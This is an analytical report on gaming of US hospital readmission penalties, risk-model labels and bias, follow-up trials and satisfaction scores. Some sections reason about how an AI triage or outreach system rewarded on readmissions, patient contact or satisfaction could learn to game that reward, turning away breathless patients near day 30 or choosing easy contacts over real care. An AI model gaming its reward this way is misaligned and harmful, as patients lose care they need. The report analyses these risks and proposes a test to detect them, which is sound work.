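When observation stays are counted both as returns and as original (index) stays, more than half of the apparent fall in readmissions disappears, and the fall for targeted conditions is no longer larger than the fall for other conditions. These two results have somewhat different causes. When Sabbatini and colleagues counted observation stays only as returns, the fall for targeted conditions shrank to 0.72 points, but it was still 0.31 points larger than the fall for other conditions. Placing returning patients under observation therefore accounts for most of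 the first result. The second appears only when the calculation also includes patients whose original stay was under observation.

*Hospital Revisits Within 30 Days After Discharge* (2019), by Wadhera and colleagues, counted every kind of return to the hospital among patients with the same three conditions between 2012 and 2015. According to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Revisits Have Increased Since Implementation of Program Intended to Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019), emergency visits and observation stays after discharge rose by more than readmissions fell, so patients came back more often overall. Wadhera told the Advisory Board (2019) that colleagues around the country "are being nudged to provide care in these settings" to make readmission rates look lower. His account is anecdotal, but it describes intent, which billing data can't show.

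### Other reasons why observation grew

Hospitals would have used observation more even without the HRRP. Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractors, firms that look for overpayments, were refusing to pay for short admissions they thought should have been outpatient care. In October 2013, Medicare introduced the two-midnight test for admission. Both gave hospitals a reason to use observation for any patient, recently discharged or not. Growth in observation is therefore weak evidence of gaming, even though it lowers the readmission rate just as gaming would.

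Several of the same researchers tested the link directly in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023), which tracked observation as a share of 7.2 million hospital stays. Between the program's announcement and the first penalties, the share grew about equally fast for targeted and other conditions. After penalties began, it grew faster for targeted conditions, but only by 0.02 percentage points a month. The researchers think the question should now be considered settled. They see audits as a likelier cause, since auditors identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in fiscal 2013, while readmission penalties came to $521 million in fiscal 2022.

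That seems too strong, because Wright and colleagues grouped hospital stays by the diagnosis for each stay, without separating patients who had recently left hospital. If doctors used observation more readily only for recently discharged patients, the millions of other stays would dilute the change. A heart failure patient who returned with a urinary infection would be counted in the comparison group.

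Their financial argument has a similar gap. Billing a stay as observation can cut the hospital's payment by more than 75%, and the average penalty in 2018 was $217,000, so a hospital that relabelled stays indiscriminately would lose more than it saved. But at the hypothetical hospital above, relabelling one returning heart failure patient's stay would give up perhaps $7,500 and save up to $50,000 in penalties. Selective relabelling would therefore be profitable for a hospital above its peer median if it can tell which patients count, though this doesn't show that hospitals do it.

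The official readmission rate doesn't count patients who return for an emergency visit or an observation stay. Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, examined 76,936 admissions for the six conditions at a Milwaukee hospital network between 2015 and 2023. Of 11,633 returns within 30 days, 72.7% were readmissions, 19.8% were emergency visits and 7.5% were observation stays, so the official rate left out about 27% of returns. The data come from one academic centre, and because they pool all nine years, they don't show whether the uncounted share grew.

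### Discharge from the emergency department

Nearly nine in ten unplanned readmissions pass through the emergency department, so the decision there whether to admit a patient matters more than anything on the discharge checklist. In *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department*, Hsuan, Carr and colleagues (2020) asked whether that decision changed when readmission penalties began. They used data on 9.9 million discharges of Medicare patients in California, Florida and New York from 2010 to 2014. Among patients who returned to an emergency department within 30 days, they compared those whose initial stay was for a condition targeted by the penalties with all others.

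Before the penalties, hospitals readmitted 65.8% of returning patients with targeted conditions. Afterwards they readmitted 64.8%, while the figure for other patients stayed at 59.4%. The adjusted difference was 0.9 percentage points. Hsuan and colleagues estimate that this could account for about half of the program's effect on readmissions, if the overall effect is as small as one earlier study suggests. They also checked that observation stays did not explain the difference.

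Hsuan and colleagues found that the drop came mainly from patients who returned with heart failure, whose chance of admission fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group. They found no significant change in borderline cases, where one might expect a drop, such as chest pain with no clear cause or a urinary infection. There was also none for sepsis, heart attack or stroke, where hospitals admitted about 96% of returning patients throughout. Emergency doctors usually admit patients with heart failure, but some can go home safely with a dose of diuretics and an early clinic appointment. The fall may therefore reflect better outpatient care, but it may also reflect doctors sending home patients who needed a bed. The study didn't follow what happened to the patients sent home.

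In *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, Gupta (2021) tried to separate these explanations by comparing hospitals that faced penalties of different sizes. Gupta attributes about half of the decrease in readmissions to better quality and the rest to selective admission of returning patients. Deaths after heart attack also fell. An earlier version of the paper reports that admission rates dropped substantially for returning patients who could trigger a penalty, but not for those who could not. Better outpatient care alone should have helped both groups. That version also reports "suggestive evidence of harm" to the affected patients, although deaths within 30 days fell overall.

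The gains were uneven across conditions. In the *Online Appendix*, Gupta finds that hospitals facing penalties treated heart attack patients more intensively, including with more angioplasty, a procedure that reopens blocked arteries. For heart failure, the condition for which Hsuan and colleagues found fewer admissions, the only significant change in treatment was that hospitals followed recommended practices less often.

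Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, question whether the program changed readmissions at all and argue that most earlier studies could not identify its effect. The penalty is zero up to a threshold and then rises steadily, so if hospitals respond to it, their later readmission rates should bend at the same threshold. They found little sign of a bend. If they are right, the program caused less improvement and less gaming than other studies suggest. Their result is consistent with hospitals' limited control over readmissions, since about two-thirds of those within 30 days happen after the first week, when they depend more on the patient's life at home and on other doctors. Still, a test at the threshold can miss a response that all hospitals share, such as a general reluctance to readmit.

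### Delay past day 30 and avoidance of high-risk patients

A readmission on day 31 carries no penalty for the hospital. Delaying an admission past day 30 is hard when the patient can't breathe, but easier when the patient could manage another two days on a higher dose of diuretics or spend days 29 and 30 under observation.

The evidence that hospitals delay admissions past day 30 is indirect. When Hsuan and colleagues repeated their analysis for patients who returned 31 to 45 days after discharge, they no longer found a significant fall in admissions. Hospitals therefore seem to have changed their behaviour only within the penalty period. That fits a response to the penalty, but it doesn't show that anyone postponed an admission. Admissions bunching just after day 30 would be better evidence of that. Wright and colleagues cite a study which found that hospitals without penalties used significantly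 more observation for heart failure patients just before day 30 than just after. Few medical reasons would produce a change at that exact point. Surprisingly, though, these were not the hospitals paying penalties, which one would expect to do this more. Perhaps some hospitals avoided a penalty by using observation carefully, but the comparison can't establish that.

A hospital can lower its readmission rate by avoiding high-risk patients at their first visit. The risk-adjustment formula makes allowance for hospitals that treat very ill patients, but only for illness that appears in the record. It gives two women with the same diagnoses the same expected chance of readmission, even if one lives with her daughter and the other lives alone on a third floor and can't afford her tablets.

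Suppose all 1,000 patients in the earlier example have an expected readmission rate of 16%. With 170 readmissions against 160 expected, the ratio is about 1.06, ignoring the model's pull towards the average. Now suppose 50 of the patients actually have a 40% chance of readmission, for reasons nobody recorded. If the hospital keeps those 50 under observation at their first visit instead of admitting them, or transfers them elsewhere, its readmissions fall by 20 but its expected readmissions fall by only 8. The ratio becomes 150 ÷ 152, or about 0.99, so the hospital no longer owes a penalty if the peer median is 1.

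There is less evidence that hospitals avoided high-risk patients than that they changed their admission decisions. Ziedan and Kaestner cite earlier work in which Ziedan found no evidence that the characteristics of a hospital's patients changed with its penalty status. This is mildly reassuring, but the patients a hospital would gain by avoiding are those whose risk doesn't show in the recorded characteristics. Hospitals may also have done little to avoid these patients because they couldn't identify them in advance.

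### Deaths before readmission

A patient who dies at home 12 days after discharge still counts in the readmission rate as a patient who was not readmitted, just as if she had fully recovered. Khera and colleagues describe this rule in the study discussed below. Deaths are therefore the obvious balancing measure, a second measure that could reveal harm from improving the first. Two studies from 2018 used much the same Medicare records but reached opposite conclusions about deaths.

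Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, divided 8.3 million hospital stays between April 2005 and March 2015 into four 30-month periods: two before the program was announced, one between the announcement and the start of penalties, and one after penalties began. Among heart failure patients, the share who died within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, then by 0.49 points after the announcement and 0.52 points after penalties began. The later increases exceeded the first by 0.22 and 0.25 points. For pneumonia, the corresponding differences were 0.22 and 0.40 points. Most of the added deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted.

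Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, calculated adjusted monthly death rates from 2006 to 2014 and tested whether the trend changed in April 2010, just after the program was announced, or in October 2012, when penalties began. Deaths after discharge were already rising for heart failure and pneumonia before 2010, and neither trend changed significantly at either date. The trend in readmissions turned sharply downwards in 2010. Khera and colleagues conclude that no evidence linked the program to an increase in deaths.

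Much of the disagreement is about how deaths would have changed anyway. Khera and colleagues report that heart failure deaths after discharge were flat in 2006 and began climbing in 2007. Wadhera and colleagues' first period includes that turning point, so the change between their first two periods mixes flat months with rising ones and probably understates how fast deaths were climbing by 2010. If so, some of the excess they found would be a continuation of the earlier trend.

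For heart failure, the two studies' results are also closer than their conclusions. In Khera and colleagues' data, the death rate rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement and 0.010 after it. Over 30 months, the extra 0.006 a month raises the average death rate by about 0.09 points. The upper end of their uncertainty range for that extra rise, 0.015 a month, would raise the average by about 0.22 points, which is what Wadhera and colleagues reported. Khera and colleagues' finding of no significant bend in the trend is therefore compatible with a real increase of that size. The two studies do conflict on pneumonia, where Khera and colleagues' trend flattened slightly after the announcement.

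The change in death rates also depends on whether deaths are counted from admission or from discharge. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission for any of the three conditions, and they say further research must establish whether the policy caused the rise after discharge. If hospitals send more dying patients home or to a hospice, deaths move from the hospital stay to the month afterwards without any more people dying. A later study, described by Medical Xpress (2020), suggests that such a shift in end-of-life care explains some of the increase. Medicare's claims don't routinely record the cause of death or what care a dying patient wanted, so none of these studies can distinguish a peaceful death at home from one that hospital care would have prevented.

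But a change in hospital deaths can also change the rates of death and readmission after discharge, because it affects which patients survive to leave hospital. *Error in Text* (2018), a published correction to a commentary on Khera and colleagues' study, notes that the long decline in hospital deaths slowed after the announcement for two of the three conditions. The decline later resumed.

Adjusting for patients' illnesses makes the heart failure result even harder to interpret. The unadjusted share of heart failure patients who died in hospital or within 30 days of leaving rose from 12.7% in 2006 to 13.6% in 2014. The adjusted share fell, because patients in the later records had more serious illnesses. Care improved if those patients really were sicker, but it may not have if hospitals had just recorded more illness.

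If Hsuan and colleagues' estimate holds more widely, changed decisions in the emergency department are unlikely to explain an increase in deaths as large as the one Wadhera and colleagues found. About 264 of every 1,000 patients with targeted conditions return to an emergency department within 30 days. A fall of 0.9 percentage points in their chance of admission means about 2.4 fewer admissions per 1,000 discharges. The excess in heart failure deaths is 2.2 to 2.5 per 1,000. To account for that excess, nearly every patient turned away would have had to die when admission would have saved them. On the other hand, if one in ten of them died because they were not admitted, deaths would rise by only about 0.02 percentage points, which neither study could detect. The national death rate is not sensitive enough to show whether the patients whom hospitals stopped admitting came to harm.

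The dispute therefore remains unresolved for heart failure and pneumonia, but there is little disagreement about heart attack. Wadhera and colleagues found that deaths after discharge fell relative to the earlier trend once CMS announced the program, Khera and colleagues found no change, and Gupta found a fall. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (2019) found that deaths after heart attack fell 1.52 points below the projected rate among Black patients and stayed close to it among white patients.

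### What a triage system could learn from the same reward

A triage system rewarded for fewer readmissions could influence several of these decisions. What follows is inferred from the formula and from how hospital staff behaved, rather than from findings about AI used with patients.

Its most direct influence would be at the return visit. Suppose the system loses one point for each patient readmitted within 30 days, and a woman with heart failure comes back breathless on day 10. Recommending admission loses a full point. If she goes home and has a 30% chance of being admitted before the 30 days are up, the expected loss is 0.3 points. If a night under observation cuts that chance to 10%, the expected loss is 0.1. The system would learn to recommend observation first, home second and admission last, however badly she needs a bed. It would lose nothing if she died at home without being readmitted.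 With only a day left on day 29, the expected loss from sending her home might be 0.02 points, so the incentive to turn her away is strongest just before the period ends.

A doctor would still sign the order, and could overrule a bad recommendation. But the system can also affect the patient's care less visibly, by giving her a lower urgency level or by directing her to a clinic when she phones. The clinic may be the right place for her, but the reward doesn't measure whether she needed an ambulance instead.

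At a first visit, the system could favour observation over admission for patients with a high risk of returning, which would keep them out of the measure. To do this, it would have to predict readmission better than CMS's risk adjustment does, for instance by reading in the notes that a patient lives alone. Hospital staff may have lacked that ability, so the weakness of the evidence that they avoided such patients is limited reassurance about software. Delaying readmissions past day 30 would be less of a risk in a system that only sorts arrivals than in one that also books appointments and admissions.

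The system could do all this without any information about Medicare's penalties, as long as it had the reward and some way to infer when the patient last left hospital. The closest human parallel is in the earlier version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, where admissions fell only for patients who could trigger a penalty. A hospital could look for the same pattern in software by submitting pairs of records that are identical except for the discharge date, one 29 days ago and the other 31. Two days should hardly ever change whether a breathless patient needs a bed, so a consistent difference in the recommendations would suggest that the reward was influencing them. The test would miss a system that had become less likely to admit heart failure patients regardless of when they were last discharged.

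## How readmission-risk models decide who gets follow-up care

A hospital can lower its readmission rate as Medicare intended, with phone calls, medication checks and early clinic appointments after discharge. Hospitals rarely have enough staff to offer these to everyone, so many use readmission-risk models to choose which patients get them.

### From a patient's record to a call list

In *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a model of this kind at a hospital in Taiwan, which does not yet use it for care. They trained the model to predict whether the same hospital would readmit a patient within 30 days, using age group, sex, length of stay, broad diagnosis and where the patient is going next, all of which are available at discharge. They trained it on discharges from 2017 and tested it on 21,081 from 2018, where it reached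 an AUC of 0.816. The hospital's existing rule for flagging patients reached 0.527, barely better than guessing.

Someone then has to decide which predicted risks lead to a follow-up call. Po and colleagues set their cut-offs so that about half of patients would fall in the lowest tier and 5% in the highest. These cut-offs help with planning nurses' workloads, but they aren't based on evidence about who benefits.

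| Tier | Predicted risk | Discharges in 2018 | Readmitted | Suggested follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 12.6% | 10,120 | 6.5% | Routine |
| Moderate | 12.6% to 30.1% | 6,271 | 18.5% | Nurse follow-up, medication check |
| High | 30.1% to 77.5% | 3,739 | 47.3% | Case manager's review |
| Very high | 77.5% or more | 951 | 81.1% | Review by a team from several disciplines |

A programme limited to the top two tiers would cover 22% of discharges but miss 42% of readmissions, because the lower tiers contain so many more patients.

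Kaiser Permanente, a US health system with its own insurance plans, introduced a model-guided programme at its 21 Northern California hospitals in 2016 and 2017. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. At 6 a.m. on the planned day of discharge, the records system calculates the patient's risk of readmission or death within 30 days. Anyone at 25% or above automatically joins the programme. A case manager visits the bedside, phones within 48 hours of the patient's return home, arranges an appointment with the patient's own doctor, and then calls weekly until day 30. Patients at 45% or above, or without social support, get a call every other day in the first week. The discharging doctor decides on follow-up for patients below 25%, so a patient at 24% may get no calls. *A Neurosymbolic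 Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) proposes the same kind of automatic flag for people with diabetes.

### What the label leaves out

In the Taiwanese data, 233 patients died within 30 days of discharge. The hospital had readmitted 105 of them before they died, but the other 128 have the same label as patients who recovered. Adding deaths to the label barely changed the model's results, since there were 8,536 readmissions and so few deaths. Including deaths would probably matter more in a model for heart failure alone, where death soon after discharge is much more common.

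A label based on readmission to the same hospital also counts a patient as having stayed well if she went to a different hospital, or if she got worse at home and had no way to travel. Hospital records don't show how many patients are in the second group. If they tend to be poor or to live alone, the model will underestimate the risk for such patients and move them down the call list.

A label can also be too broad, as in the study by Po and colleagues, who could not separate planned returns from unplanned ones. One diagnosis category, for planned admissions and discharges, accounted for 62.5% of the model's total reliance on its inputs, and the hospital recorded a return after 74% of the discharges in that category. When they removed those discharges and refitted the model, its AUC fell to 0.726. The "very high" tier therefore probably contains many people who already had a return booked,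 which a phone call could not and should not prevent.

Errors in the outcome a model is trained to predict are easy to miss because the model still produces plausible scores. An earlier version of the Taiwanese analysis counted only readmissions on days 15 to 30, which gave a readmission rate of 9.7% instead of 20.8%. The team found the mistake in an audit while revising the paper.

*Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a model developed at Amsterdam UMC to predict unplanned cardiac admission or death within two years. Its label includes death, as Kaiser's does, but the model has the opposite purpose of identifying patients at very low risk, whose clinic visits doctors could space further apart. A gap in the label is more dangerous here because a patient wrongly rated low-risk could lose care she already has. Including deaths also doesn't solve the problem of untreated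 illness.

### When cost stands for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a clear case of a harmful label in a deployed health algorithm. The study examined a commercial model that US health systems use to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people a year. The model does not predict readmission, but it is also used to allocate scarce follow-up care. At the academic hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

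The model used insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, and those with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure readings and blood test results than White patients with the same score.

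In a study by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to how the health system treats Black patients and how much those patients trust it. An untreated illness adds nothing to a patient's costs, so a model that predicts cost accurately will rate that patient as healthier than she is.

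The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures how far the original selection was from treating equally ill patients equally. Readers often mistake it for the effect of changing the label, which the researchers tested separately by training three new models on the same kind of data with different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

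| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the selected group nearly doubles between the first label and the last, although the three models differ by only a few points in the costs and illnesses they capture. A buyer who compared the models on accuracy might therefore think the choice of label hardly mattered. The middle row is the closest to a readmission model, because both labels record hospital use. Readmission models may therefore have a milder form of the same bias, although the study did not test a readmission label.

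Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used past records, so it shows a fairer ranking but not an improvement in anyone's health. A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy, since it misses undiagnosed conditions.

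### Risk of readmission and benefit from a call

Even a perfect prediction of a patient's readmission risk doesn't show how much a follow-up call would help. Suppose a call cuts one patient's risk from 60% to 57%, and another's from 25% to 15%. The first might have advanced heart failure that will bring him back whatever a nurse tells him, while the second might have misunderstood her new prescription. Ranking by risk puts him ahead of her, and a more accurate model would do so more reliably. But giving 100 places in the follow-up programme to patients like her would prevent about ten readmissions, compared with about three for patients like him.

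Studies of these models often assume that patients at different levels of risk are equally easy to help. *Assessment of Machine Learning vs Standard Prediction Rules for Predicting Hospital Readmissions* estimates that a machine-learning score could prevent a similar number of readmissions while treating 25.5% to 54.9% fewer patients than older scores. That holds only if the patients it ranks higher are as easy to help as those the older scores select. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation based on surgical patients at a UCLA hospital, in which a clinician sees up to eight patients a day and prevents 10% of the readmissions that would have happened among them. This rule lowers a 60% risk of readmission by 6 percentage points and a 25% risk by 2.5, so ranking by risk is correct by assumption. The simulation is more informative about timing. One model prevented up to 1.8 times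 as many readmissions as two standard scores with similar AUCs because its predictions were ready earlier in the stay.

Marafino and colleagues tried to estimate benefit directly from Kaiser's records. For a patient with characteristics *x*, the quantity they want is

τ(*x*) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = *x*],

where Y(1) is the outcome with the programme and Y(0) the outcome without it, each counted as 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise. A value of −0.10 means that the programme lowers the risk by ten percentage points. No patient has both outcomes, so the method sorts patients into small groups with similar ages, illnesses and past admissions, and compares those who had the programme with those who did not. Marafino and colleagues calculate that choosing patients by estimated benefit could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions a year as choosing them by risk.

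That projection depends on patients below 25% risk, who received usual care, so their benefit has to be inferred from patients at higher risk. The comparison also assumes that the records capture every important difference between patients who had the programme and those who didn't.

Kaiser's risk score predicts readmission or death, but the estimate of benefit counts only readmissions. If a nurse phones a woman, hears that she is breathless and sends her back to hospital, the call may save her life and still count as a failure. A hospital that chose patients by this estimate could call fewer people like her. Estimating the effect on deaths as well would reduce this risk, although those estimates would be less certain because deaths are rarer.

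### How a successful model spoils its later data

A successful follow-up programme changes the records used to train the next model. For example, a hospital might call every discharged patient whose predicted risk of readmission is 25% or higher. Among 1,000 patients with a 30% risk, the calls might reduce readmissions from 300 to 200. If the hospital retrains its model on these records without accounting for the calls, the model will give similar patients a risk of 20%, which is their risk when they receive calls. Because 20% is below the cut-off, the hospital will stop calling them, and their risk will return to 30%.

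Routine monitoring can prompt this mistake. The old model predicted 300 readmissions but only 200 occurred, so it appears to have become inaccurate, and the usual response is to retrain it.

Vaid and colleagues, from Mount Sinai in New York and the University of Michigan, simulated this problem with data from 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai and a Boston hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, retraining a model after use could improve it at first but then make it worse. A model could also spoil the data for a different one. If doctors act on a sepsis prediction and prevent some deaths, a later mortality model learns from records in which the usual link between patients' condition and death is weaker. Two models in use at the same time could interfere with each other in a similar way. These simulations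 covered intensive care, so they don't show how quickly a readmission model would deteriorate, but the same mechanism can operate wherever a model influences care and the records don't show where it did.

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track which patients a prediction has affected. This is fairly easy for a call programme, since the hospital already logs its calls. Kaiser's developers initially avoided the problem by training on stays from 2010 to 2013, before the programme existed. But as treatments and patients change, those data eventually stop reflecting the hospital's current patients and care.

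### Rewarding contact

Readmission rates take at least a month to appear, so a follow-up team needs a quicker measure of its daily work, and the obvious choice is whether it reached the patient. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reinforcement learning system that would choose when and how to contact a high-risk patient after discharge. Its options would include an AI voice agent, a text message, a nurse's call, a home visit and contact through a relative. The system's task would be to reach the patient within 48 hours, and its reward would be the patient's engagement within the period that matters under the contract. Singh and colleagues present this as a design and have not tested it with patients.

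A reward of this kind could favour contacting patients over caring for them. Suppose the system earns one point if a patient answers within 48 hours. An automated call has a 70% chance of an answer and a nurse's call 60%, because the nurse can ring only once. The system would learn to use the automated call, even if only the nurse would notice that the patient had stopped taking her diuretic. A patient without a phone might need a home visit that takes half a day and has a 30% chance of finding him. If the reward deducts any points for visits, visiting him would score poorly, and reaching him after 48 hours would earn no points.

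How serious this is depends on what counts as engagement. The follow-up is meant to lead to a medication check, a symptom check and a completed clinic visit, and a reward for those would be harder to earn with an empty call. The design also has fixed rules on consent, how often the system may contact a patient, and when it must bring in a human. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that rewards in digital health support are often short-term behaviours, and that improving them may not improve lasting health. Repeated messages can also tire patients, and a patient who doesn't reply may have given up on the programme.

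The same paper by Singh and colleagues includes a separate simulation of diabetes care that compared two policies. One was rewarded for milestones on the way to controlled blood sugar, and the other only for the final result. With otherwise matching training, 17% of simulated patients reached control under the milestone reward and 42% under the final-result reward, compared with 27% under simulated clinicians. Singh and colleagues suggest that the milestones gave too much credit for partial improvement. But fewer patients reached even the first milestone under that reward, 74% against 92%, so the policy was not trading control for easier milestones. It seems to have learned poorly overall, which makes its low control rate weaker evidence of gaming. Singh and colleagues still prefer milestones for their wider framework, partly because they match how a new Medicare programme pays for chronic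 care.

### Whether follow-up programmes reduce readmissions

The Camden Coalition's programme in Camden, New Jersey, gave patients plenty of contact with staff but did not reduce readmissions. It used daily hospital data to find patients with frequent admissions, several chronic illnesses and difficult social circumstances. Nurses, social workers and health workers visited them at home, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care. Those in the programme received an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls, and 95% had at least three encounters with staff. Hospitals readmitted 62.3% of them within 180 days, compared with 61.7% of the usual-care group.

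Without the comparison group, the programme would have looked very successful. The share of its patients with a hospital admission fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after. But the trial accepted only people with an admission in the earlier period, so the share started at 100% and could not rise. It fell about as much among patients who received usual care. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which people chosen at an unusually bad time tend to do better afterwards, whatever care they receive. When Finkelstein and colleagues instead used the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment as the baseline, the share rose by 29 percentage points.

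Any model that selects patients partly for their recent admissions creates the same illusion. A vendor could flag high-risk patients, do nothing for them, and truthfully report that their admissions fell. The trial in the Dutch *Hotspotters Project* (2025) is designed to expose this effect through two to eight months of observation before its programme begins.

The Camden trial could rule out only a reduction of more than about six points, so a small benefit is still possible. Other trials have also found no clear benefit. *TARGET-READ* (2023), from the Swiss clinical trials unit CTU Bern, reports on 1,386 patients at high risk of readmission. Of those given extra support around discharge, 21% died or had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, against 19% of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Externally Validated Machine Learning Models for 30-/90-/180-Day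 Unplanned Readmission* (2026) cites a randomised trial of remote support for people with advanced cancer, in which the two groups had readmission rates of 27.7% and 29.2%.

TARGET-READ counted deaths together with readmissions, but *Effect of Community Health Workers on 30-Day Hospital Readmissions* left out 17 participants who died before the study ended, seven in the programme and ten in the control group. That was too few to change the results much, but in a sicker population, excluding deaths could hide a real difference between the groups.

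Some programmes appear to work. Marafino and colleagues describe an early analysis that associated Kaiser's programme with about 1,200 fewer readmissions and 300 fewer deaths a year. The analysis compared changes over time and patients on either side of the 25% cut-off, which protects against regression to the mean much better than a simple before-and-after comparison. Because deaths also fell, the programme probably did not reduce readmissions by keeping sick people out of hospital. However, patients were not assigned at random, so another change at the same time could explain part of the result. The 2026 paper on prediction models also cites a meta-analysis in which decision support based on electronic records reduced readmissions by about 17%.

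Earlier randomised trials of support after discharge cut readmissions among Medicare patients by 15% to 45%, according to Finkelstein and colleagues. Camden's patients were younger than those in most of the successful trials, had more complicated lives, and had been in hospital nearly twice as often. Kaiser's programme also seemed somewhat less effective for its highest-risk patients. These differences fit the idea that follow-up helps most in the middle of the risk range, but the programmes differed in too many other ways to be sure.

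Another possibility is that the Camden programme helped the patients who took part fully. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked for the Coalition, reanalysed the trial in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*. They used patients' characteristics at enrolment to train a model that predicted who would engage, then applied it to both groups. Among the 20% most likely to engage, hospitals readmitted 19.0% of programme patients within 30 days, compared with 31.2% of control patients. The difference at 180 days was not statistically significant. The 30-day result comes from only 156 patients and is one of many comparisons, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

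If it does hold up, a hospital could improve its results by offering follow-up mainly to patients who a model predicts will engage. In Camden, 3.8% of that group were homeless, compared with 9.8% of all patients in the trial, and none had a recent arrest. Staff had also struggled to reach some patients in time, including those without stable housing or a phone. Choosing patients this way might prevent more readmissions per call, but it would give the least help to people who are already hard to reach.

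## How satisfaction scores can reward agreement and unneeded treatment

Patients who are hard to reach with a follow-up call are probably also hard to reach with a survey, so satisfaction scores describe some patients better than others. Most patients who receive HCAHPS, the standard US survey of hospital stays, never return it.

### How HCAHPS turns answers into a score

Many of the survey's questions ask how often something happened, such as how often nurses listened carefully, and offer four answers from "never" to "always". CMS's main figure, the "top-box" score, is the share of patients who chose the most favourable answer, or a 9 or 10 when rating the hospital overall from 0 to 10. The score rises when a patient's answer moves from "usually" to "always", but not when it moves from "never" to "usually", even though the second change reflects a far better stay. A hospital that wants to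 raise its score quickly therefore has reason to concentrate on patients who are already fairly content.

CMS adjusts the results for patient characteristics that affect survey answers regardless of the care received, including age, education and how healthy patients consider themselves. This protects hospitals whose patients tend to rate harshly. The adjustment uses only the answers that came back, so it can't recover the views of people the survey never reached. The adjusted scores feed into Value-Based Purchasing, which shifts a small part of Medicare's hospital payments towards hospitals that score well.

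### How a triage decision changes who answers

Only inpatients can receive the survey, so a doctor who chooses observation over admission removes the patient from it. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 people through its emergency department. 800 get a bed promptly, and 75% of them would give the top rating. The other 200 spend hours on a trolley first, and only 50% of them would. If everyone replied, the score would be 70%. Now suppose doctors keep 100 of the 200 under observation instead of admitting them, and nobody's care or opinion changes. The score rises to 650 out of 900, or 72.2%.

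The survey also excludes patients who die or are discharged to a nursing home. A triage system rewarded for satisfaction could learn to recommend observation for people who seemed likely to be unhappy, without anyone intending it. The survey's rules make this possible, but they don't show whether any hospital or system does it.

Triage also affects how patients answer satisfaction surveys. Moving an anxious, insistent patient to the front of the queue will probably please her, and a scan she doesn't need may please her more. Other patients may then wait longer. If one of them is confused, or goes home from the emergency department without being admitted, the survey will not record the delay.

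### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

Most colds and chest infections in adults are viral, and antibiotics don't help against viruses. Antibiotic prescribing for these infections is therefore a fairly clear test of whether patients reward treatment they don't need, though the evidence comes from human doctors rather than AI.

Kathryn Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic examined 8,437 telemedicine visits for respiratory infections on one US platform. According to NEJM Clinician, the 85 doctors prescribed an antibiotic in 66% of visits, another drug in 15% and nothing in 18%. The Advisory Board (2018) reports that patients who got an antibiotic gave five stars 90% of the time, compared with 72% for those who got nothing. The researchers also found that doctors who prescribed more antibiotics tended to have higher average ratings. Martinez, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Are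 physicians overprescribing antibiotics to get higher ratings from patients*, was concerned that ratings give doctors an incentive to provide unnecessary care.

CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* describes a similar pattern that the same research group found in 12,842 visits for children. But *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) found high ratings alongside very little prescribing at a different company, Included Health, whose doctors receive training in when to prescribe antibiotics and how to explain a refusal. The study began with 68,607 adult visits, of which patients rated 47,695.

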